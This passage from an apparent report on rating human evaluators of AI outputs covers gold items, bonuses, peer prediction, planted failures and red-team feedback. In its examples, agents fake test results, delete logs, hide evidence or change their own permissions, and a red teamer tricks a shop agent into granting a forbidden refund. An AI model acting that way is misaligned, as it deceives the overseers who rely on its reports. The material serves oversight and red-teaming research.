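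Reviewing disputes need not take much expert time. If a team sends 200 corrections a week, raters dispute one in ten, and an expert spends 15 minutes on each dispute, the work takes five hours a week. That is about as long as grading ten workers for a single round in the trial by Nangia and colleagues. A few raters may dispute everything, so a team can ask for the sentence, test result or rule that supports each dispute. Several disputes about one item are a reason to recheck its reference, as is widespread failure on that item.

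## Pay, bonuses and other consequences of a rating

Besides choosing what to tell raters, a team has to decide what should follow from a right or wrong rating. The rater may earn a bonus, lose access to the work or move up or down a ranking. A rating may also lead the developer to fix or hold back something in the model, and the rater may be told about it. Researchers have often tested pay, though mostly on tasks simpler than judging AI behaviour. There is very little evidence on the effects of telling raters what their work changed.

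### Telling raters what their work changed

The closest evidence comes from *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a small sum, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told some participants that their choices would teach an AI how to play. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained anything.

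People evidently care what an AI learns from them, but that doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate. These participants changed their choices to influence what the AI learned, so the choices became a worse record of how they would normally play. Likewise, a rater who knows that a rating will shape a model might mark down a true but unwelcome answer. Gold items would expose this on questions of fact, but nobody could detect it on matters of taste.

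None of these experiments showed people how their own choices had changed the AI, and no published study seems to have done this with raters. A team could test it by telling a random half of its raters each month which of their findings the developer acted on, then comparing the two halves on gold items. Such feedback would be easy to give for a written finding that led to a fix, but nearly impossible for a single comparison among the thousands that train a reward model.

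Most teams give raters only a general statement of purpose. Jain and colleagues told their raters why it matters to check AI answers for false claims. Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, told workers who highlighted disease names that they would help cancer research. Neither team compared these raters with others who got no such message.

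### Paying for care that nobody can see

A company can count the ratings it pays a person for but can't see how carefully the person read. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the company as the principal and the rater as the agent. Liu, Cai and colleagues model AI rating this way in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025).

The company first announces a base wage, mixes n gold items into the work, and promises a bonus to anyone whose answers on those items pass a test. The rater then chooses how hard to work. In one version of the model, effort is the probability θ that the rater really judges an item instead of flipping a coin. The company estimates θ from the gold items and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The rater picks the θ that best balances expected pay against effort. The company foresees this choice and designs the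 contract to maximize the value of the data minus wages.

If the company could see raters' effort, it could pay for the level it wanted. Liu and colleagues compare this ideal with what the company gets when it has to rely on gold items. They prove that the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, and that no pass-or-fail bonus can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. At this rate, going from 25 gold items to 100 cuts the gap by a factor of only about 2.4.

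Raters adjust their effort to the test. If their effort stayed fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict on a rater would fall exponentially as the company added gold items. But a rater who is almost sure to pass can put in less effort and still almost always pass. Unless the company also changes the test, adding gold items lets raters drift closer to the pass mark before the risk of failing becomes serious.

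The result depends on raters disliking risk. If they cared only about average pay, a single gold item would be enough, because the company could attach a large bonus to it. But raters have rent to pay, so few would let a month's income depend on one question.

### A worked bonus

Suppose each rater's work contains 10 gold items and anyone who gets at least 8 right earns a bonus. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time has a 98.8% chance of earning it, while a rater who guesses on yes-or-no items has a 5.5% chance. The careful rater's expected bonus is therefore higher by about 93% of the bonus amount.

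With a $5 bonus, reading carefully instead of guessing raises the rater's expected pay by about $4.67. If careful reading takes an extra 15 minutes and the rater values time at $16 an hour, the extra time costs $4 and careful reading is worth it. If it takes an extra 20 minutes, the time costs $5.33 and the rater would do better to guess.

Few people guess at everything, though. A more realistic problem is the rater who reads four items in five and guesses on the fifth, which makes him right 86% of the time. The table shows how often each rater would pass under four versions of the test:

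| Gold items | Pass mark | Careful rater (95% right) | Guesses on one item in five (86% right) | Guesses on everything (50% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 98.8% | 84.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 91.4% | 58.2% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 32 | Over 99.9% | 90.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 40 | 36 | 95.2% | 32.4% | Under 0.1% |

Increasing the gold items from 10 to 40 while keeping the 80% pass mark makes occasional guessing safer for the rater, and in the theory such guessing slows progress. With the extra items, however, the company can raise the pass mark without hurting careful raters much. If the mark is 36 out of 40, a rater who occasionally guesses misses the bonus two times in three, while a careful rater misses it about one time in twenty.

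### Choosing gold items that reveal care

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold items from their model. The answers should be close to certain, because on an item that splits thoughtful people evenly, a careful rater looks the same as one who guesses. The items should also match ordinary items in format and kind of material, so that raters treat both alike. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

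The researchers tested the second criterion on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants. Ninety people each saw nine pairs of AI answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, which looked like any other pair to half the participants. The other half saw an added sentence in those two pairs saying that this was an attention check and naming the answer to select. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the checks.

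When the gold items looked like ordinary pairs, raters who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for raters who missed at least one. When the gold items were labelled as checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with unlabelled gold items and 7 points with labelled ones, so the unlabelled items were better at separating careful raters from careless ones.

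Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The experiment was also small, and each person's score covered only seven ordinary pairs, so one mistake moved it by 14 points. In one labelled check, raters had to follow an added sentence and pick the reply that explained how to humiliate a former partner online. A rater who skimmed past that sentence and correctly chose the safer reply would have failed.

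Liu and colleagues find gold items cheaply by taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's choice on its most confident tenth of pairs matched the human label more than 90% of the time. The expert check matters because a reward model that has learned to favour long answers will be confident about some pairs for that reason alone. Items on which a model is very confident also tend to be easy, so they catch raters who aren't reading but are a poor test of whether a rater can find a subtle error.

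### Whether bonuses improve ratings

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) compared the effect of a bonus with the effect of better instructions. In the study, 307 people judged from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a wheelchair user could get in. One group got precise rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. Another got a looser version of the same rules, and a third got only the general principle that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of the £4.50 base payment if 8 out of 10 randomly chosen answers were right.

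People with precise rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% of the time for people with looser rules and 74.9% for people with the general principle. The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% overall. Its effect was statistically significant only among people with precise rules, who reached 86.7% when they could also earn the bonus. People who could earn the bonus spent 3.14 seconds on each image, compared with 2.47 seconds for those who couldn't.

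People given the precise rules did better partly because one of the researchers had labelled the photographs by following those rules. People given only the general principle lost marks for accepting a ramp without a handrail, a requirement they had never seen. Much the same happens when a team scores raters against guidelines it hasn't shared. The bonus made people work more slowly, but people can't discover an unexplained rule by taking more time.

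The size of the reward for trying harder also matters. A person who is right 78.2% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 answers right. For a person who is right 80.1% of the time, the chance is about 68%, so the average improvement was worth only about 17p to the rater.

Jain and colleagues tested a bonus on their fact-checking task, which is much closer to AI rating. Raters earned an extra hour's pay if they rated at least six sentences and got 80% right. Among raters who worked without AI help, accuracy on the sentences where the AI checker was unsure rose by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. On the subset of these sentences that the AI checker got wrong, which people also found harder, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely significant. The bonus did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from following its mistakes.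 Many raters may have thought 80% was out of reach.

These results suggest that bonuses make raters more attentive, which helps when closer attention would reveal an error and the rater knows what counts as one. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of people who make decisions with AI, warns that large bonuses may not produce better work. It advises researchers to identify the behaviour they want to reward and test the scheme on a small group first.

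### When some items take much more work

Flat pay per item gives raters a reason to skim long items. An agent transcript with 200 steps, for example, takes far longer to read than one with 10 but pays the same. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compared several remedies, using workers who drew boxes around every face in photographs with 1 to 14 faces. The quality of their work fell as the number of faces rose.

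The researchers scored the workers from 0 to 100 on how closely their boxes overlapped the true ones, with a missed face counting as 0. Three of the arrangements used visible gold (test items with instant feedback).

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| One price for 1–7 faces and a higher one for 8–14 | 73.7 |
| Price set in advance at 4 cents per face | 69.1 |
| 4 cents guaranteed, the rest paid afterwards for each correct face | 59.5 |
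| Visible gold with a warning for poor work | 75.5 |
| Visible gold with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
| Visible gold with bonuses, blocking and a display of the worker's current tier | 79.3 |

Paying in proportion to effort made the work worse. When the price depended on the number of faces in an image, workers chose the higher-paying images first. When most of the pay came afterwards, they apparently either didn't trust a stranger to pay it or didn't think the small guaranteed sum justified the work. A team that pays raters extra for long transcripts should therefore fix the price in advance and assign the transcripts itself.

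The difference between a warning and a bonus was not statistically significant. The last arrangement did best, but it changed several things at once, so it is unclear which helped most. It gave workers many test items early on (the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th, 13th and so on) and about one in twenty after the 50th. Anyone who failed a test item got another one straight away, and three failures in a row could lead to a block. A banner showed each worker's average accuracy and tier.

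Quality declined over time among workers who saw test items only at the start, but held steady among those who continued to receive them. As with Nangia and colleagues' elimination rounds, some of the improvement may also come from which workers stayed, since many left after a few tasks once they encountered the checks.

Good and colleagues used a similar rule. Workers saw their errors on one abstract in ten and lost access if they scored below 0.5 out of 1 on three test abstracts in a row. Only one of the 145 workers lost access. That worker had averaged 0.62 across 24 abstracts, compared with 0.76 for a typical worker. This is weak but not terrible work, and the decision rested on three abstracts. A team should look at a person's other work before removing them on so little evidence.

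### How raters respond to being scored

When raters' pay depends on their scores on gold items, they have a reason to learn which items are gold. If each batch of 100 items contains 10 gold ones, a rater gets through a pool of 50 gold items in five batches and then starts to see repeats. Crowd workers can also use browser plug-ins to warn one another about test items. Raters who recognise the gold items can take care on those and hurry through the rest, so the team gets poor-quality ratings despite excellent gold scores.

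The usual remedy is to keep replacing gold items, especially visible ones. Another is to choose them after the work is done, as Laux and colleagues did when they drew ten answers at random from each person's finished set. A team can do this with live work by having experts judge a random sample of finished items without seeing the raters' verdicts. Raters can't recognise these items in advance, and the items are no different from ordinary work. The method takes expert time and delays pay.

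Pay can also teach raters to copy other people's judgements. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it "soft" rejected candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' preferences, as OpenAI described it, but much less sense for learning what the public thinks, because people who disagree for good reasons lose the work. Good and colleagues also showed workers how others had marked the same ordinary abstract, which could encourage copying.

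Removing raters changes the conclusions drawn about a model as well as the quality of the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered the most inconsistent raters out of existing sets of ratings. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters may have been careless, but a developer whose safety figures change that much should report them with and without the removed raters.

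Accuracy bonuses encourage raters to avoid hard items. A rater who gets 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right averages 77.5% on an even mix, and can raise that to 95% by skipping every hard one. Jain and colleagues let raters skip sentences but asked them to avoid doing so. To discourage skipping, a team can assign items instead of letting raters choose, and pay the normal rate when a rater gives a sensible reason for passing an item to an expert.

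Rank-based pay has drawbacks of its own. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office tasks, measured how long people took to do the same work. Each day, the top 25% of those whose work met an expert's quality standard earned 1.5 times their base daily pay, and finishing faster than a colleague improved a person's score. This suits a study of working speed, but it would reward raters for rushing through transcripts, and a rater who explained a tricky rule to a colleague would be helping a competitor.

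Errors in the reference answers cost careful raters money. Suppose 2 of the 10 gold items in the earlier example have wrong reference answers. The careful rater's chance of the bonus falls from 98.8% to 69%, while the guesser's stays at 5.5%, because a random guess is as likely to match a wrong answer as a right one. The expected gain from working carefully instead of guessing drops from 0.93B to about 0.64B.

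Teams therefore need an appeal process before they attach money to gold items. CVAT's *Immediate job feedback*, documentation for an image-labelling tool, describes a simple version. A worker who finishes a job sees their score and the minimum required. If they disagree, they can redo the work and ask for a new score a limited number of times. This helps a worker who made a mistake, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer key. The researchers in the face study recommend letting workers flag faulty test items, which they can do only if they know which items were tests. If gold items are hidden, a team should reveal any item that cost a rater money, leave it out of the score until an expert has ruled on the appeal, and repay everyone else who lost money on it.

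### Paying for honest doubt

A rater who earns money only for right answers has a financial incentive to guess rather than admit to being unsure. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a study of explanations written by AI models that interpret images, instead added 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, and left the total unchanged for "I'm unsure". The total could not fall below zero.

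Under this scheme, a rater who thinks an answer has probability p of being right expects to earn 10p − 10(1 − p) cents by giving it, which is positive whenever p is above one half. On a yes-or-no question, a rater can always pick the side that seems at least as likely, so "unsure" never pays better on average than answering. To make raters choose "unsure" below 80% confidence, a wrong answer would have to cost four times as much as a right one earns. The zero floor weakens the scheme further, since a rater with an empty account loses nothing by guessing. Without a floor, though, raters could end up owing money. Giving everyone a starting balance that mistakes reduce is one way to avoid this.

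Raters give more information if they state a probability and are paid by a rule that rewards honesty. Under the quadratic rule, which forecasters use, a rater states a probability p that an output contains a serious error. The payment is B × (1 − (1 − p)²) if it does and B × (1 − p²) if it doesn't. On average, a rater who believes the probability is q earns the most by stating q, and earns less the further p is from q.

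If B is 10 cents, a rater who is really 70% sure earns an average of 7.9 cents by saying 70%, 7.3 cents by saying 95% and 7.5 cents by saying 50%. These differences are small, so the payments alone may not change anyone's behaviour. Their main value is that raters aren't penalised for admitting doubt, and the team can use the stated probabilities to measure calibration and send uncertain cases to an expert.

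### Paying without reference answers

All of these schemes need a reference answer for at least some items. Peer prediction needs none, because it pays raters according to how their answers relate to those of other raters. The idea, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains, is that truthful and informative answers are more useful for predicting what others will say.

Just paying raters to agree with each other doesn't work. Suppose 10% of outputs contain a problem, and two honest raters each flag 80% of the outputs with problems and 5% of those without. They would give the same verdict on about 88% of items. Two raters who pass everything unread would agree on every item and earn more.

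One solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway, which is the rate at which one rater's verdict on an item matches the other's verdict on a different item, from the agreement rate on items both raters judged. For the honest pair, the rate on different items is about 78%, so they score 10 points. The pair who pass everything score 100 − 100, or 0. In another version, the Bayesian Truth Serum, each rater gives a verdict and guesses how many others will give the same one. Raters earn more for verdicts that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

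The weakness is collusion. Suppose half of all answers run over 300 words and two raters agree to flag exactly those. They match on every shared item and on half of the mismatched ones, so they score 50 points, five times the honest pair's score. Raters who both habitually trust long answers and flag short ones are also paid for it, without ever talking to each other, and the scheme gives neither a reason to stop. Random pairing makes deliberate collusion harder but has no effect on shared habits.

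*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models, and reports that it resists deception. This is limited evidence about paying people, who can talk to each other on workers' forums. With human raters, peer prediction is safest as a supplement. A team could reserve a few gold items for cases where a common rating habit leads to the wrong judgement, such as a short answer that is correct or a long one with an invented citation, and pay the peer bonus only to raters who get most of these right.

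## Keeping raters alert to rare failures

Even careful, well-paid raters tend to miss problems they rarely see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have mostly studied it with images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find objects such as tools in cluttered pictures. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose about fourfold.

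Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 clear ones into the ordinary work of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months. About 1% of the images the specialists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 planted ones. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The session was obviously a test, so prevalence wasn't the only difference, but the specialists were unlikely to try harder in a test than with images they thought came from real patients.

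The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a game in which players search baggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a failure such as an agent deleting its own logs turns up in one transcript in 1,000, it falls in the under-0.15% range, even if other failures are common.

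### How much evidence a rater needs

People miss rare targets mainly because they want stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability to tell targets from everything else (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger increases in reluctance, so the average increase may be too high.

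Some reluctance is rational. Let p be the prevalence of failures, and let L be how many times more often a piece of evidence turns up in transcripts with a failure than in sound ones. Flagging does more good than harm when

L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a missed failure and a false alarm are equally bad, a rater should flag a transcript only when the likelihood ratio L exceeds 99 at 1% prevalence, 9 at 10% and 1 at 50%. Suppose an agent reports that its tests passed, but the log shows no sign of them, and this happens 20 times as often in transcripts with a real failure as in those without one. At 1% prevalence, the chance of a failure is 20 / (20 + 99), or 17%, so the rater should pass the transcript. At 10%, it is 20 / (20 + 9), or 69%, so the rater should flag it.

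But misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm may waste 15 minutes of an expert's time, while a missed cover-up may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. If a miss is 11 times as harmful as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag at 1% prevalence falls from 99 to 9. In theory, a team could apply this lower threshold by telling raters to flag anything with more than a 1 in 12 chance of being a failure.

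Raters should be told that missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, but that probably isn't enough. The specialists in the mammogram study presumably knew that missing a cancer is worse than ordering an extra scan, and they still missed 30% of cancers. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying people for the targets they find also reduces the tendency to miss rare ones. A more direct remedy is to show raters failures more often.

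### Adding targets on purpose

A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe's group tried this with X-ray images of luggage (described in Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). People judged 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Scattered among these were ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target and people got feedback on each answer. With the bursts, people missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same.

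Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on professionals in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners checked five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They were better at detecting weapons in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. d′ also rose in this study.

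Extra targets can improve detection without coming in bursts. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained one, each followed by feedback, raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays about as much as a burst of targets did. False alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

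Chen and Howe's own experiments were less encouraging. They added enough images with targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image. When the target was a letter, hits rose and there was weak evidence that d′ improved. When people had to tell blurred discs, which stood for malignant tumours, from discs with sharp edges, hits rose but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. There was no sign that d′ improved in this task, and Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics.

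These results fit together if planting works best when a target is hard to notice but easy to recognise. Anyone who looks at a T can identify it, so people who look harder find more Ts without making many mistakes. A blurred disc stays ambiguous however long someone looks, so people who become readier to report one also report more harmless discs. Transcripts contain both kinds of failure. If an agent emailed a customer list to a stranger at step 140, a rater who reads that step will recognise the failure. Whether an agent deliberately gave weak advice can remain unclear even after careful reading, so planting such cases may mostly produce false alarms.

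### What feedback adds

Becker and colleagues also tested planted targets without feedback. People looked for two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Without feedback, people got better at finding only the frequently planted letter. With feedback, they got better at finding both, although the gain on the other letter was small. One likely reason is that people miss some of the planted targets, and a target they miss can't change their sense of how common targets are.

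Feedback on every item can make raters less alert to rare failures. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every judgement. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, which reinforces the impression that there is little to find. Summaries at the end of a block showed no such effect, but that result comes from a single publication.

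The effects of feedback can last beyond the round in which raters receive it. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, 803 people used a phone app to judge whether images showed skin cancer or a harmless mole, 80 images at a time. After a round with feedback in which 20% of the images were cancers, they were more cautious about reporting cancer in the next round. After a round with feedback in which half were cancers, they were more willing to report it. Rounds without feedback had no clear effect. The effects of feedback lasted through the whole next round, and there was no sign that they faded when that round came a day or more later.

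For transcript review, this suggests telling raters immediately whether they caught or missed a planted case, and giving feedback on the transcripts they rightly passed in a summary at the end of the batch. The mix of cases in training also matters, because a new rater who practises with instant feedback on a realistic queue, where almost every transcript is sound, may learn to expect no failures.

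### Threat image projection

Airports already use threat image projection (TIP) software on a large scale. It inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that the software put it there. The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* gives the purpose as keeping officers "focused and attentive" and shaping their training. Many countries require TIP, and under European Union rules screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

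There is less evidence that threat image projection (TIP) improves detection than its wide use suggests. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using TIP detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and governments keep the performance data secret.

TIP can also be used to measure performance. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study that used planted threats to track screeners' hit rates through their shifts. Under a high workload, the hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. Planted transcripts could similarly show whether raters miss more late in the day, which would be a reason to schedule breaks. They are less precise for measuring individual raters. If ten raters share 100 planted cases,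 each sees ten, and a rater who catches eight could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### A queue of 1,000 transcripts

Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain a serious failure. Adding 100 planted cases makes 110 failures among 1,100 transcripts, or 10%. The effect on a rater who follows the threshold rule depends on d′. If the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve for sound transcripts and the same curve shifted up by d′ for failures, the rater flags anything stronger than

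d′/2 + ln(required ratio) / d′

With d′ at 3, the cut-off is 3.03 at a required ratio of 99 and 2.23 at a ratio of 9. These are the expected results when both mistakes cost the same:

| | No planted cases | 100 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts to read | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 10% |
| Required ratio | 99 | 9 |
| Real failures caught, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Sound transcripts wrongly flagged, out of 990 | 1 | 13 |
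| Reading time at 10 minutes each | 167 hours | 183 hours |

Planting known failures helps raters catch three more real ones. Raters spend 17 more hours reading, and experts spend about three more hours checking false alarms if each takes 15 minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if the failures are serious. With harder cases, where d′ is 2, planting raises the number of real failures caught from 1 to about 5 and the number of false alarms from fewer than 1 to about 18. If the false alarm rate reached the 20% that Chen and Howe saw, experts would have 198 false alarms to check, which would take about 50 hours.

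Real raters don't follow the rule this closely. The specialists in the mammogram study caught 70% of cancers at 1% prevalence, far more than the rule predicts when misses and false alarms are equally bad, so planting cases may help less than the rule suggests. Results from images also may not apply to reading. Recent research on spotting misbehaviour in transcripts often uses AI models as reviewers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, has them score from 0 to 100 how strongly they suspect that an agent did something its user did not ask for. Whether feedback on planted cases helps people who do this job is still an open question, so a team should test it on its own raters.

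Scores like these can also be used to raise prevalence. If an AI monitor sends people the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 transcripts, and these include 8 of the 10 failures, people read a tenth as much and prevalence rises from 1% to 8%. As with an AI critic, people should also review a random sample of what the monitor cleared. Failures will be very rare in that sample, so it is a sensible place for planted cases.

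### Making planted cases believable

The planted failures have to resemble the real ones. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, all the planted displays in one condition contained the same letter, and people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often and inspected no more of the display than before, which may explain the result. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle appeared as a target in 44% of images, and people still missed just as many guns, which appeared in 1%.

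If every planted transcript contains an invented test result, raters will get better at checking test results but may do no better at noticing that an agent has changed its own permissions. A team should list the kinds of failure it worries about and plant examples of each. If 100 planted cases are divided among five kinds, each kind appears in about 1.8% of the queue, above the rate at which the game players did well. If they are divided among 50 kinds, each appears in about 0.2%, close to the rate at which the players did badly.

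Airport baggage screening shows how planted cases can be recognisable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, and that 26% showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

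Screeners at one airport caught 88% of planted threats. If they recognised some of them as fakes, that figure overstates how well they would find a real bomb. Raters could likewise recognise a planted failure in a transcript if an agent behaves sensibly for 80 steps and then announces that it will hide the evidence, or if a file vanishes and then reappears in a later step.

Real failures are the best source of planted ones. None of the specialists in the mammogram study reported noticing a planted image, because the images were genuine mammograms with invented names and numbers. A team can do the same with confirmed failures from earlier tests, changing the names and dates. Some of the cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had once passed as clear, and failures that raters previously missed would be similarly useful. Old failures may not look like a new model's, so the team also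 needs to write some. It can check them as Riz à Porta and colleagues did, by asking people who do the job whether each one looks real.

### Telling raters that planting happens

Raters should be told that some transcripts are planted, but not which ones. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets and why they were there, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The participants still became more willing to report targets, so secrecy isn't necessary. A short notice would be enough, such as "Some transcripts in your queue contain failures that we put there, because real ones are rare and easy to miss. You will learn which ones as soon as you submit your rating."

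Researchers have falsely told people that they had missed targets, which made them find more targets. Doing this to raters would teach them that a team's corrections can be lies, and the rest of the team's feedback works only if they believe it.

The rating tool has to intercept flags on planted cases, or the team will investigate incidents that never happened. In the mammogram study, specialists learned that an image was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, which kept the invented patient out of the records. Specialists who missed the abnormality got no feedback. A rating tool can show raters who miss a planted failure which step contained it.

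### Correcting the reported failure rate

Planted cases should not count as the model's failures. In the example, raters catch 8 real failures and about 78 planted ones. Dividing all 86 by 1,100 would give a failure rate of 7.8%. The first correction is to remove the planted cases from both numbers, which leaves 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%.

The second correction accounts for failures the raters missed. They caught 78% of the planted cases, so if real failures are equally hard to spot, the 8 they found imply a total of about 8 / 0.78, or 10 failures, which is 1%. With so few found, chance alone makes anything from about 0.4% to 2% plausible. If the planted cases were easier to spot than the real ones, the true rate is higher than the estimate.

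This assumes that experts have checked every flag. If they haven't, a team can estimate the rate from the flags alone:

failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

Raters flagged 21 of the 1,000 unplanted transcripts, or 2.1%. With a false alarm rate of 1.3% and a hit rate of 78%, the formula again gives a failure rate of about 1%. But if the team had mistakenly put the false alarm rate at 2%, the formula would give about 0.1%. When failures are rare, checking the flags is much safer than relying on the formula.

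Planting also changes how raters judge unplanted transcripts. In the example, flags on these transcripts rise from about 6 to 21 although the model is the same. As with a correction in the middle of a batch, this can make one model look worse than another, so the planting rate should stay the same throughout any comparison.

### Answering a real find

With 100 planted cases and 10 real failures, about ten of every eleven failures a rater catches are tests. Raters may come to assume that anything alarming is a test and write it up carelessly.

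The immediate feedback makes this worse. A rater who catches a planted case gets a reply within a second, while one who catches a real failure may wait a week for experts to settle it. To the rater, that silence looks the same as the silence after a false alarm. Catching a real failure, the most valuable thing a rater can do, would then get the weakest response.

A rater who flags a real failure therefore needs a quick reply, even before anyone has confirmed it. When a rater flags an unplanted transcript, the tool can immediately display the message "This one is not a test. An expert will look at it today." The message should not praise the rater for a catch, because it also follows false alarms. Once the expert has decided, the team should tell the rater the verdict, the reason and, if the failure was real, what it is doing about it. In the example, this means answering about 21 flags for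 every 1,000 transcripts.

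## Feedback for people who red-team a model

Red teamers see at once whether a model misbehaved, but its reply answers only the first of their questions.

Suppose a red teamer talks a shop's customer-service agent into announcing a refund that the shop's rules forbid. They don't yet know whether the agent sent the money, how serious the shop thinks that is, or whether someone else has already reported the same trick. Later, they may also want to know what the developer did about it and whether the trick still works. A team can therefore give feedback at six points: the live reply, a judge's check, a severity grade, a duplicate notice, a report of the fix and a chance to retest. Most of the projects described here concentrated on the first two.

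### The model's reply

Even before chatbots became common, researchers showed people how a model reacted to their attempts to fool it. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people write examples that a language model gets wrong but another person gets right. The writer immediately sees the model's answer and the probability the model gave it. Writers can explain why they think an example fooled the model, and other people check that the example is valid. The models only classified short texts or answered questions about them, so it was usually clear what counted as an error. Even so, the question-answering task needed an automatic rule that judged the model's answer by comparing its words with those in the writer's answer.

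Success is harder to define when the target is a chatbot and the aim is harmful behaviour. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowd workers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave workers twice as many chances to catch a failure, and Anthropic used their choices to train a model that scores harmlessness.

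As models improve, red teamers learn less from the live reply, because nearly every attempt fails. In later rounds of a project that fed into Dynabench, fewer than one in ten of crowd workers' attempts produced a verified error. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in late 2025 in which 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. Someone attacking that model would see about 199 failed attempts for each success, with little to show which ones came close. Dynabench partly solved this problem by showing writers the model's probabilities, so they could see its confidence falling. A developer could similarly show trusted red teamers how close an attempt came to setting off a safety filter, though the same display would help a real attacker.

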